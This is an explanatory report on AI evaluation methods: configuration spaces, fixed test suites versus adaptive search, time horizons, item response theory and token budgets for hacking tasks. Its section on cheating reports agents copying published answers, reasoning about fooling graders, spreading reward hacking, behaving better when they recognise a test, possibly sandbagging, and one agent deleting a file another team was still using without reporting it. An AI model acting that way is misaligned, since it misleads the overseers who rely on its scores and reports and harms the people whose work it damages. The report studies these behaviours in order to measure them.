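# Fixed Test Suites and Adaptive Search in AI Model Evaluation

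## Model configurations and why evaluators cannot test them all

An evaluation of an AI model consists of a set of tasks and a way of grading what the model produces. Developers and government institutes run evaluations to learn, among other things, whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and the results inform their decisions about safeguards. The score depends on the model, the instructions and tools it is given, what it remembers from one step to the next, and how much computing it may use. Different choices of these settings can produce very different scores, and there are far too many combinations to test them all.

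A large recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a shared set of test tasks) made of small turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. In November 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to *Results*, the score table of ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's model, Astra scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

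ARC Prize published more detail on the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, released in September, gives Astra's score and cost in both setups at six levels of reasoning effort, which is how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapted score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapted cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
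| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The two setups differ in memory. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work. With these changes, Astra with reasoning switched off scored 34 points higher than its best score in the standard setup. On the games Astra solved in both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens (the word fragments models read and write) in the adapted one.

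The table also holds a warning for anyone hoping to tune one setting at a time. Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points in the standard setup and less than one point in the adapted one. An evaluator who had tried different effort levels only in the adapted setup would have concluded that effort hardly matters. And in the standard setup low effort did worse than none at all, which few people would have guessed. (Small differences deserve less trust. Under its testing policy ARC Prize makes a single pass through the benchmark and does not average, so the ordering of the adapted scores may be chance.)

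### The basic terms

A configuration is the full setup in which an evaluator tests a model: the prompt, the scaffold, the tools, the token budget and the sampling settings, which control how random the model's word choices are. The configuration space is the set of all configurations the evaluator is willing and able to try. ARC Prize uses "configuration" more narrowly, for a file that lists the model's name, reasoning level and token limits. Extra tools are off unless the file lists them. Dangerous-capability testing requires the broader definition because an attacker has no reason to leave the tools off.

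The scaffold is the program that calls a model repeatedly, keeps its memory and connects it to tools. Many people, including ARC Prize, call it a harness. A run is one attempt by one configuration at one task. The token budget is the most text, counted in tokens, that the model may process in one run.

A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do. A model that could write working malware but refuses every request for it has the capability without the propensity. Evaluators have to measure both, because someone who finds a way around the refusals still gets the malware.

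Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform a task as well as it can. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, lists the usual techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. They include prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, scaffolds, and groups of model instances that criticise each other's work. The protocol cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times more compute would have. An evaluator who skips this work risks under-elicitation, reporting less ability than the model has because the configurations tried were too weak.

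### Counting a small space

Suppose an evaluator has written 10 prompts and built 4 scaffolds, and has 6 tools that can each be on or off. There are 2^6 = 64 subsets of the tools, counting the empty one. Add 3 token budgets and 2 reasoning settings:

10 × 4 × 64 × 3 × 2 = 15,360 configurations.

With 100 tasks and 5 repeats of each, testing one configuration takes 500 runs, and testing all of them takes 7.68 million. At an illustrative $10 a run, testing a single model in every configuration would cost about $77 million.

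This example is small. Adding a seventh tool would double the total, and the ten prompts are a tiny sample of the possible ones. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 different prompts that are ten tokens long. Almost all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list.

The evaluator could spend less by starting from one baseline configuration and changing a single setting at a time, which takes 22 configurations, 11,000 runs and $110,000. This works if the settings act independently, but the Astra results show that they sometimes don't. Another cheaper plan is to run each configuration once, on one task, for $153,600, but a single pass or fail gives almost no information about a configuration.

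Real studies reach these limits quickly. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared only three scaffolds on five models, using 139 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. With three attempts at each question, the plan required 6,255 runs, of which 5,907 finished. The scaffolds were a plain loop of thinking and acting, a team of planner, actor and rater, and a planner followed by an executor. On the harder questions, the accuracy of one model, Claude Opus 4.7, differed by 28 percentage points between scaffolds when runs spoiled by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when they were counted as failures. Part of the gap may also come from tools, since the plain loop had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds.

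No scaffold performed best in every case. On the harder questions, the planner-actor-rater team beat the plain loop for Anthropic's models but not for Google's or OpenAI's. An evaluator therefore can't choose the best scaffold using last year's model, or another company's, and assume it will also be best for the model being tested.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in a much smaller set of configurations, two setups at six effort levels each. The 12 benchmark runs cost about $358,500 in total, and each exceeded the $10,000 limit that ARC Prize's own policy sets for a single evaluation.

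### Fixed suites and adaptive search

Evaluators cannot test everything, so they have to decide what to leave out. They can use a fixed suite, which is a set of tasks and test settings chosen in advance and used unchanged for every model. They can also use adaptive search, in which they use earlier results to choose which configuration or test to try next.

Fixed suites descend from psychometric tests and from benchmarks for computers. In the First World War the US Army gave one printed intelligence test, the Army Alpha, to more than a million recruits, so that officers could compare men who had never met the same examiner. Computer engineers later timed standard programs on rival machines, and machine-learning researchers took up the habit with shared datasets. (Psychometricians did not stay with fixed tests, though. Many computerised exams now choose each question according to the answers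 so far.)

Adaptive search descends from several older methods. One is evolutionary computation. In the 1960s, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel in Berlin improved physical designs by making random changes and keeping the ones that worked better. Another is fuzzing, which began in the late 1980s when Barton Miller's students at the University of Wisconsin fed random characters to Unix programs to see which would crash. Early fuzzers did not use the results of earlier inputs, but later ones keep the inputs that reach new parts of a program and build on them. A third is hyperparameter tuning, in which researchers choose settings such as the learning rate before training a neural network, using the results of past training runs to pick which settings to try next.

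A budget of $100,000 buys 10,000 runs at the price above. An evaluator who tests each configuration in full can cover 20 of them, about 0.13% of the space. An evaluator who adapts gives a few runs to each of several hundred configurations and spends the rest of the money on those that do well, which samples far more of the space for the same price. However, two models that go through separate searches face different tests, so a gap between their scores may reflect differences between the searches rather than the models.

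### Four questions an evaluator may be asking

Which method is right depends on what the evaluator wants to know, and people often run together four different questions.

A fixed suite is the right choice for comparing models, because the test conditions then cannot explain a difference in scores. ARC Prize keeps its standard setup for this reason. It separately reports results from the adapted setup, which measure how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it.

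To find the highest score that any configuration can reach, the evaluator should search adaptively for higher-scoring configurations, then retest the best one on tasks not used in the search. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually need to know this score, because a determined attacker will also look for the configuration that works.

Evaluators who want to learn what kinds of failure exist need an adaptive search that rewards variety. Otherwise, the search will return many versions of the first failure it finds.

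To estimate how often a model fails, the evaluator should draw test cases at random from the use the model will actually get, without using earlier results to choose them. The frequency of failure is usually a question about propensity, and it is the question a search can most easily mislead people about. If a model misbehaves on 1 in 1,000 ordinary requests, and testers looking for failures find 50 bad responses in 200 tries, their 25% rate reflects how well they searched and does not estimate how often customers will see bad responses.

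### Why a success counts for more than a failure

If a model completes a task in one configuration, it can do the task. If it fails in every configuration that the evaluator tried, it may still be able to do the task in one that the evaluator did not try. In symbols, write s(c) for the true success rate of configuration c, T for the set of configurations tested and C for the whole space. Since T is part of C,

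max s(c) over T ≤ max s(c) over C.

The best tested configuration therefore sets a lower bound on the model's ability. More testing can raise the bound and can never lower it. (This holds for true success rates. A measured score can also be too high by luck, especially if the evaluator picked it as the highest of many.)

Results from GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, show how loose the bound can be. On one ARC-AGI-3 game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when the company ran it with retained reasoning and condensed conversations, the two features that later helped Astra. The model was already on sale, so the leaderboard understated what an available model could do.

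A success proves ability only if the model did not guess a multiple-choice answer, see the solution in its training data or trick the grader. The success may also depend on the model's tools. ARC Prize tried GPT-6 Astra in a third setup, where it could write and run code, and for one maze game it wrote a route-finder and a program that modelled the moving patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. That distinction matters when comparing the model with people who had no such tools, but it matters little when assessing danger, because the attacker will have the tools too.

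Some evaluators say that their scores are lower bounds. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, says this about its estimates of how long a task AI systems can complete. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and did lighter work on the rest. The bound is therefore probably tighter for some models than for others, and readers can't see this difference in a chart of the scores.

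How much effort an evaluator should put into configuring a model depends on who might misuse it. The AI Security Institute points out that malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject expertise and computing resources. A configuration that needs a team of engineers and a month of computing is little guide to what a lone amateur could do, but leaving it out would be reckless when the concern is a hostile state. Even so, the evaluator will have tried only some of the configurations a capable attacker could build, which limits what can be concluded from a search that finds nothing.

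### Counting repeated attempts

Models give different answers to the same prompt, so the number of attempts matters as well as the configuration. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

When p = 5%, a model has a 5% chance of solving the task in one attempt (pass@1), a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts (pass@10), and a 99.4% chance in 100 (pass@100).

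The formula applies to one task at a time, and using an average success rate in it gives badly wrong results. If a model succeeds 10% of the time on half the tasks in a suite and never on the others, its average success rate is 5%. Its pass@100 over the suite is only about 50%, because more attempts don't help with tasks the model cannot do.

With only a few repeats it is better to count directly. If c of n runs on a task succeeded, the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success is

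1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. One success in five runs gives a pass@2 of 1 − 6/10 = 40%. Putting p = 1/5 into the earlier formula gives 36%, which is too low on average.

The right k depends on the threat. Someone attacking a test copy of a program on their own computer can try thousands of times and will know at once when an attempt works, so a high k is realistic. Someone following a model's instructions for a dangerous laboratory procedure may have materials for two or three attempts and no quick way to tell a good answer from a bad one. Pass@100 would badly overstate how much the model helps that person.

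## Keeping a fixed test suite for comparisons between models and over time

Two scores can be compared only if the number of attempts and the other test conditions match. Suppose one model scored 40% last spring and its successor scores 55% today, but with a newer scaffold and twice the tokens. Nobody can tell how much of the 15-point gain came from the model. A fixed suite keeps these conditions the same, so any difference in scores comes from the model or from chance.

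Fixing the test also lets another laboratory repeat it and get roughly the same score, and it stops people from trying prompts until they get the answer they want. Without fixed settings, a company could make its own model look best by spending far more time on that model's prompt than on a rival's, or make a dangerous model look harmless by stopping at the first weak prompt. Writing down the settings in advance prevents both, although the company can still choose which suites to publish.

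Evaluators have to freeze the grading code, tools, internet access, time limits, sampling settings and number of repeats as well as the tasks, because any of these can change a score. The analysis can change it too. The gap Starace found between scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7 halved when crashed runs counted as failures, so the evaluation plan should include a rule for crashed runs, along with the statistical methods. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in the curve fitting behind its published results. The correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones, so the apparent rate of progress changed even though the models' performance had not.

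### AISI's cyber time horizons

The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a fixed setup to track how fast models are getting better at hacking. Its measure is the time horizon, which METR researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Human experts attempt each task, or estimate how long it would take them. The evaluator then runs the model on all the tasks and fits a curve for the probability that it completes a task that takes a human t minutes:

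P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α − β log2 t))).

Here α reflects the model's overall ability, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the t at which P is 50%, which is 2^(α/β). The 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β). If β were 0.7, the 80% horizon would be about a quarter of the 50% one, so AISI's 80% figures are not directly comparable with METR's headline 50% figures.

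The tasks in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. Every model gets a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI says that this understates what the models can do. It keeps the cap so that it can compare results over time, and because without the cap the newest models fail too rarely for AISI to find where success falls off and calculate a horizon.

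In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, and leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI reported on later, were well above both trends.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token cap to 50 million increased the frontier time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a sevenfold rise takes about 13 months (log2 7 × 4.7), so changing this one setting moved the result about as much as a year of new models would.

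The slope changed as well. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, it would double about every 2.9 months at the larger one. (AISI fitted the two budgets to a different set of models from the one behind the 4.7-month estimate, so 2.9 months is only an illustration.)

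The cap flattens the trend because it restricts the newest models most. Longer tasks take more tokens, and according to AISI, an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that would take a person an hour, so a limit of 2.5 million starts to cut runs short at about the length of task the newest models can manage. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones do.

The reported rate of progress therefore depends on the budget the evaluator fixed. Each trend is correct for its own budget, and which one matters depends on how much the attacker can spend. The cost of a fixed number of tokens also falls with the price per token, so 2.5 million tokens become a smaller share of what an attacker can afford. AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets and reports success at each.

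### Changing the suite without breaking the series

Every suite eventually needs new tasks, and the simplest way to continue the series is to run some of the old models on the new suite. METR (2026) did this in January. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which AISI develops. METR then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the old series. These are some of the 50% horizons:

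| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

On the new suite, estimates fell for the oldest models and rose for the newer ones, so the trend became steeper. Counting from 2023, the horizon doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The uncertainty is large in any case. GPT-5's new estimate could be anywhere from 117 to 480 minutes.

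Because METR had changed the tasks and the software together, it needed extra runs to separate the two effects. It ran five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect. o3's horizon was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect. Comparing scores task by task, METR found a statistically significant difference for only two models, GPT-4o and o3, both of which scored higher in Vivaria. On the new tasks, three models had nearly the same horizons in both programs. Most of the shift therefore came from the tasks and from chance.

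Evaluators can't rerun a model once its developer has withdrawn it. Very old models can also be impractical to run. For example, GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have needed major changes to the scaffold, so METR joined their old scores to the new series. An evaluator can prepare for this by running a new suite on current models before their developers retire them, and by including a few open-weight models in every round, since anyone who has saved a copy can run them again.

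The other way to connect two suites is to keep some anchor items, which are tasks that appear in both. Evaluators then use item response theory, a method from educational testing, to put all the tasks and models on one scale. In a common version, the probability that a model with ability θ solves a given item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply success rises with ability. When θ equals b, the model has a 50% chance. (For multiple-choice questions, evaluators often add a third parameter for lucky guesses.) The time-horizon curve has the same shape, with the logarithm of human working time in place of difficulty.

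Only the difference between θ and b matters, so adding 3 to every ability and every difficulty would change no prediction. Two suites analysed separately therefore have unrelated zero points, and the anchors are needed to put them on the same scale. Suppose an old model solved 60% of the old suite and a new model solves 60% of a harder one. Both suites contain the same anchors, all equally difficult and with a = 1. The old model solved 50% of them and the new model solves 88%. Since ln(0.50/0.50) = 0 and ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2, the new model's ability is 2 units higher, even though both models scored 60% on their own suites. The formula can also predict how the old model would do on new tasks without anyone running it. If the new model solves those tasks half the time, the formula predicts that the old one would solve them about 12% of the time.

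In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) tested a way to extend a suite repeatedly. They estimate the anchors' parameters once, using a group of reference models, and then hold those parameters constant. When they add a dataset, they estimate only the parameters of its items. The more usual method re-estimates everything each time. This shifts the scale, so ability estimates published last year no longer match this year's.

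In a study using data from about 400 models on question-answering benchmarks, 100 anchor questions per dataset were enough to predict a model's full score on that dataset to within 2 to 3 percentage points. The anchors have to cover the full range of difficulty, because the error rose substantially when Habba and colleagues kept only the most discriminating questions. The advantage over choosing questions at random was modest with 100 anchors and larger with 25.

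Dangerous-capability suites rarely have that much data. On one of the two collections Habba and colleagues used, the method needed roughly 100 reference models to become reliable, and METR had 14. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 conditions and found that the estimation methods that can handle large benchmarks may rank models unreliably when there are few models or when their abilities are unusually distributed. With a dozen models and a few dozen long tasks, rerunning old models is the safer way to link scores.

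Anchors also stay in use longest, so their answers have the most time to leak. If new models have seen some of the anchors, every new ability estimate comes out too high. An evaluator can check for this by looking for anchors that have become much easier relative to the others, though the check fails if they all leaked together.

### Saturation and leaked answers

A suite is saturated when the best models solve nearly everything in it. AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt, even with the token cap, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. METR has a similar problem. According to a notice added in May 2026 to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

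In item response theory, easy tasks provide little information about a model's ability. The information from a task is a²P(1 − P), where P is the model's probability of success and a is how sharply the task distinguishes between ability levels. For a given a, this is greatest when the model succeeds half the time, and it takes about 13 tasks at a 98% success rate to provide as much information as one at 50%. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) uses a related warning sign, the slope of a task's success curve at the ability of the best model so far. When the slope is close to zero, further improvement in ability barely changes the probability of success.

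The remedy is to add harder tasks before the old ones become too easy to distinguish between models. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) proposes doing this automatically. If a model is beyond the range of the anchors, a search looks for new items that the model passes about half the time. A panel of reference models then takes these items so that the evaluator can place them on the existing scale. The evaluator can't place them if every model on the panel fails them, because the results then show only that the items are very hard.

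Time horizons also require knowing how long people need for the tasks, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of its 31 longest tasks. Faulty tasks limit scores too, so if 2% of tasks are broken, even a perfect model scores 98%. According to a METR (2026) note, that would be enough to put every model's 99% horizon at zero.

Leaked answers raise scores without any change in ability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an AI testing group within the US standards agency NIST, searched its own logs for examples. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes how GPT-5 and o3 found published solutions to hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and copied the answers. Agents also found one answer in a configuration file that CAISI had accidentally left accessible to them.

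*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found far more cheating. In its audit of 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, 37.1% of passes under the ordinary prompt involved cheating. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Kouremetis reports that CAISI found cheating in only 0.3% of its Cybench logs. That figure counts failed runs as well as passes, which explains part of the gap, and CAISI's logs came from earlier models.

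Cheating distorts comparisons between models as well as total scores, because a model that does the tasks as intended scores lower than one that cheats (NIST, 2025). Instructions only partly prevent cheating. The strictest prompt in Kouremetis's study cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under it.

Evaluators can keep tasks private, cut off the internet and read the transcripts, but each measure has a drawback. Outsiders cannot repeat a private test, and repeatability is one of the main reasons for having a fixed suite. Cutting off the internet removes a tool that real attackers have. Reading every transcript takes too long, so evaluators use an automated judge, which misses some cheating. AISI therefore treats the cheating rates from its own automated monitor as lower bounds.

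### A fixed suite for cheating

Evaluators also want to measure the propensity to cheat for its own sake. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that includes a fixed test of cheating. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the lowest rate as 0.8%, for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the highest as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

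A difference of 62 points is far too big to be chance, but a single scenario could produce a small difference. The score is an average of 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one and never in the others gets 4%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so one scenario could account for the difference between it and Astra. Only adding scenarios would help, because the doubt is about whether another 25 would give the same order, and repeating the existing ones more often would not settle that.

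Rates found by searching would be harder to compare. Anthropic cautions that a model may have a low rate only because the search missed the version of the scenario that would make it misbehave. Gray Swan avoids that problem by giving every model the same 25 scenarios. But it did not sample them from real use, so the 0.8% figure is not an estimate of how often Astra cheats on everyday jobs.

The rate also depends on how an agent's teammates behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) ran 17 experiments with six models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% of them cheated when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. A suite that tests agents one at a time would miss this effect.

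Grading also introduces error, because a judge has to decide what counts as cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count of cheating reliable for the planted loopholes, but the program would not detect an agent using a different one.

Models can also recognise that they are taking a test, and may then behave better than usual. A suite that stays the same for years is easy to recognise. If newer models are better at recognising tests, that could partly explain a falling rate of cheating. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that agents reason explicitly about fooling the grader, so at least some of them know there is one.

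An evaluator can change names, file layouts and other surface details between rounds, though this makes the suite a little less fixed. The evaluator can also report separately the runs in which the model mentions a test, but this misses runs in which the model recognises the test without mentioning it.

For capability tests, the corresponding worry is that a model will fail on purpose. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but found no evidence that they did it unprompted.

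### The same setup or the same effort

Even a private suite with plenty of hard tasks can favour one model over another through its scaffold. GPT-4o and o3 did worse when METR changed its testing software. The Trends Report shows that in late 2024, the best scaffolds from outside developers raised average success on a software-repair benchmark by almost 40% over a basic agent, although the gap later shrank. An evaluator can run two or three standard scaffolds and publish all the results, but that doubles or triples the cost, and scaffolds written for last year's models may all fail to use the same new ability.

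The alternative is to fix the effort. The evaluator gives every model its own search, with the same budget, and then compares the best configurations found, using held-out tasks. Write c0 for the standard configuration and cA(E) for the configuration that a search with budget E finds for model A. The two comparisons are

same setup: s(A, c0) − s(B, c0)

same effort: s(A, cA(E)) − s(B, cB(E)).

Suppose model A scores 60% and model B scores 50% in the standard setup, but after a search of 2,000 runs for each, A reaches 65% and B reaches 75%. B is then the better model for someone who can do that much tuning. The standard scores are useful for following a trend cheaply from one release to the next. Evaluators who want to judge which model would help a determined attacker more should use the scores after the search, provided that the search budget resembles the attacker's. An evaluator who wants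 both has to reserve part of the money for the fixed suite.

METR has moved some way towards equal effort. In its original series, it used one scaffold for most models and modified it slightly for o1 and o1-preview, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It now chooses and adjusts a scaffold for each model on a small set of development tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set. It also checks whether the model had enough tokens. But METR does not promise the same number of hours for every model, so its current results fall between the two kinds of comparison.

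Equal effort is hard to define because the same budget buys many more runs on a cheap model than on an expensive one. Dollars are a better unit than runs for estimating what an attacker could achieve, since attackers have budgets too. A search that begins from prompts written for one company's models also gives those models a head start. Searches involve luck, so a single search per model can rank the models incorrectly. Repeating the whole search a few times for each model shows how much the result varies.

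An equal-effort series that runs for several years needs a frozen search method, just as an ordinary series needs a frozen scaffold. If an AI model writes the prompts during the search, the evaluator should keep using the same version of that model, or rerun the searches on the older tested models after upgrading it. Otherwise, improvement in the prompt-writing model will look like progress in the models under test.

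## Splitting the budget across tokens, prompts, scaffolds and tools

An evaluator can spend a search budget on longer runs, more attempts, better prompts, a different scaffold or extra tools. The best split depends on how much the next $1,000 spent on each would raise the score. That amount changes as the budget is spent, because the first improvements to any one setting are usually the cheapest. It also differs between models and kinds of task, so a split that worked last year is only a starting guess.

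### Five ways to spend eight GPU-hours

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) made the most direct comparison. It gave a hypothetical attacker less than $36 of computing, equal to 8 hours on an H100 data-centre chip, and measured how far five methods could improve a hacking agent. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model, and its tasks came from InterCode CTF, a set of high-school competition puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. Wei and colleagues removed 10 broken tasks, then used 54 of the other 90 to develop the agent and 36 to test it. The attacker had no outside help, so the only feedback for improving the agent was which tasks it had solved.

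| Method | What the budget buys | Possible with one attempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Up to 33 attempts per task, at 20 rounds of interaction each | No |
| More rounds per attempt | Up to 5 attempts at 50 rounds each | Yes |
| Prompt refinement | Up to 15 attempts, with the model rewriting the prompt after each failure | No |
| Self-training | 7.1 GPU-hours to collect 33 successful runs, train on them and test | Yes |
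| Workflow refinement | About 2 GPU-hours for each new version of the scaffold, plus 1.3 for the final test | Yes |

The unmodified agent solved 58% of the test tasks in a single attempt of up to 20 rounds. The best result within the budget was more than 40% higher in relative terms, or above 81%. Some of that gain comes from allowing several attempts per task, since the 58% is a pass@1 score.

Prompt refinement ranked first, ahead of repeated sampling, even though the budget covered fewer than half as many attempts, because each new attempt made use of the last failure. Repeated sampling and extra rounds also gave large gains. Self-training and workflow refinement used most of the budget before the test began, leaving enough for at most three attempts at each task. Training for longer also made the model's attempts more alike, which lowered its success rate over many attempts.

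The ranking changes if the attacker cannot start again, for instance because a login page locks the account. Having only one attempt rules out repeated sampling and prompt refinement. Extra rounds helped up to 40, which used about 2.5 GPU-hours, but added nothing beyond that, so any remaining budget has to go on preparation, meaning self-training or workflow refinement. An evaluator should therefore determine whether the attacker can retry before dividing the budget.

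The ranking may not carry over to current models. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and in long runs it often got stuck repeating the same command, which newer models do less. The test set had only 36 tasks, and Wei and colleagues' confidence intervals account for random variation between runs but not for the choice of tasks. Their minimum recommendation, which carries over more easily, is to increase the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and to publish the evidence that it has stopped.

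### Larger token budgets

Tokens are the easiest part of the budget to increase, since the evaluator only has to raise a limit. Until late 2025 this seldom helped with hacking tasks. Many models lost track of their progress or could not recover from a mistake, so longer runs mostly added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, shows that newer models do benefit from larger token budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, compared with the 2.5 million it uses for its trend series, and condensed the history so that the model could keep working. About 8% of the tasks could be solved only with a budget above 10 million tokens.

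Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings at about 5.4 points each, so the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per run. The average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

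Irregular proposes tracking the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at small budgets, where almost no attempts succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone who wants many successes cheaply, but the average can hide how expensive the last few are. Suppose 100 runs cost $10 each and 40 succeed, for $25 per success. Doubling the cost of each run brings 10 more successes and raises the average to $40, but the 10 extra successes cost $100 each. A state that needs one particular success would still pay for the larger budget, though a criminal looking for profit might stop at the smaller one.

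The gains continue further on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent attacks in many steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two of AISI's ranges. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. Newer models made a bigger difference than tokens did. At 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps on a corporate network, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. On the other range, an industrial control system, the newest models averaged fewer than 1.5 of 7 steps. AISI has since seen Mythos Preview complete both ranges.

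Outside hacking, the benefit of extra tokens varies. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that judges grade against doctors' criteria, every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget, so an evaluator could reasonably stop there. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and do little when feedback is weak or absent. If that is right, long runs may raise scores much less on a biology evaluation made of written questions than on a hacking evaluation.

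The time a skilled person would need for a task gives a first estimate of the token budget it needs. In AISI's data, the number of tokens in the shortest successful run grows as a power of that time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend, and AISI has checked it only for hacking and software tasks.

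### One long run or several short ones

Fifty million tokens can pay for one long run or for ten runs of 5 million. Write F(b) for the probability that a single run solves a given task within b tokens. If the evaluator splits a total of B tokens evenly between k independent runs, pass@k becomes

1 − (1 − F(B/k))^k.

Suppose F is 10% at 5 million tokens, 25% at 10 million and 50% at 50 million. With 50 million tokens to spend, one long run succeeds 50% of the time, ten runs of 5 million succeed at least once 65% of the time, and five runs of 10 million do so 76% of the time. A single long run is better if the task can't be finished in under 30 million tokens, because all the shorter runs would fail. For example, no model completed AISI's corporate network range with a budget below 30 million tokens.

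Evaluators don't need a separate experiment for each budget. If they do not tell the model its limit, they can record how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded, and one set of long runs then gives F for every smaller limit as well. (A model that knows it has only 5 million tokens might pace itself differently, so these figures may be slightly low for small budgets.)

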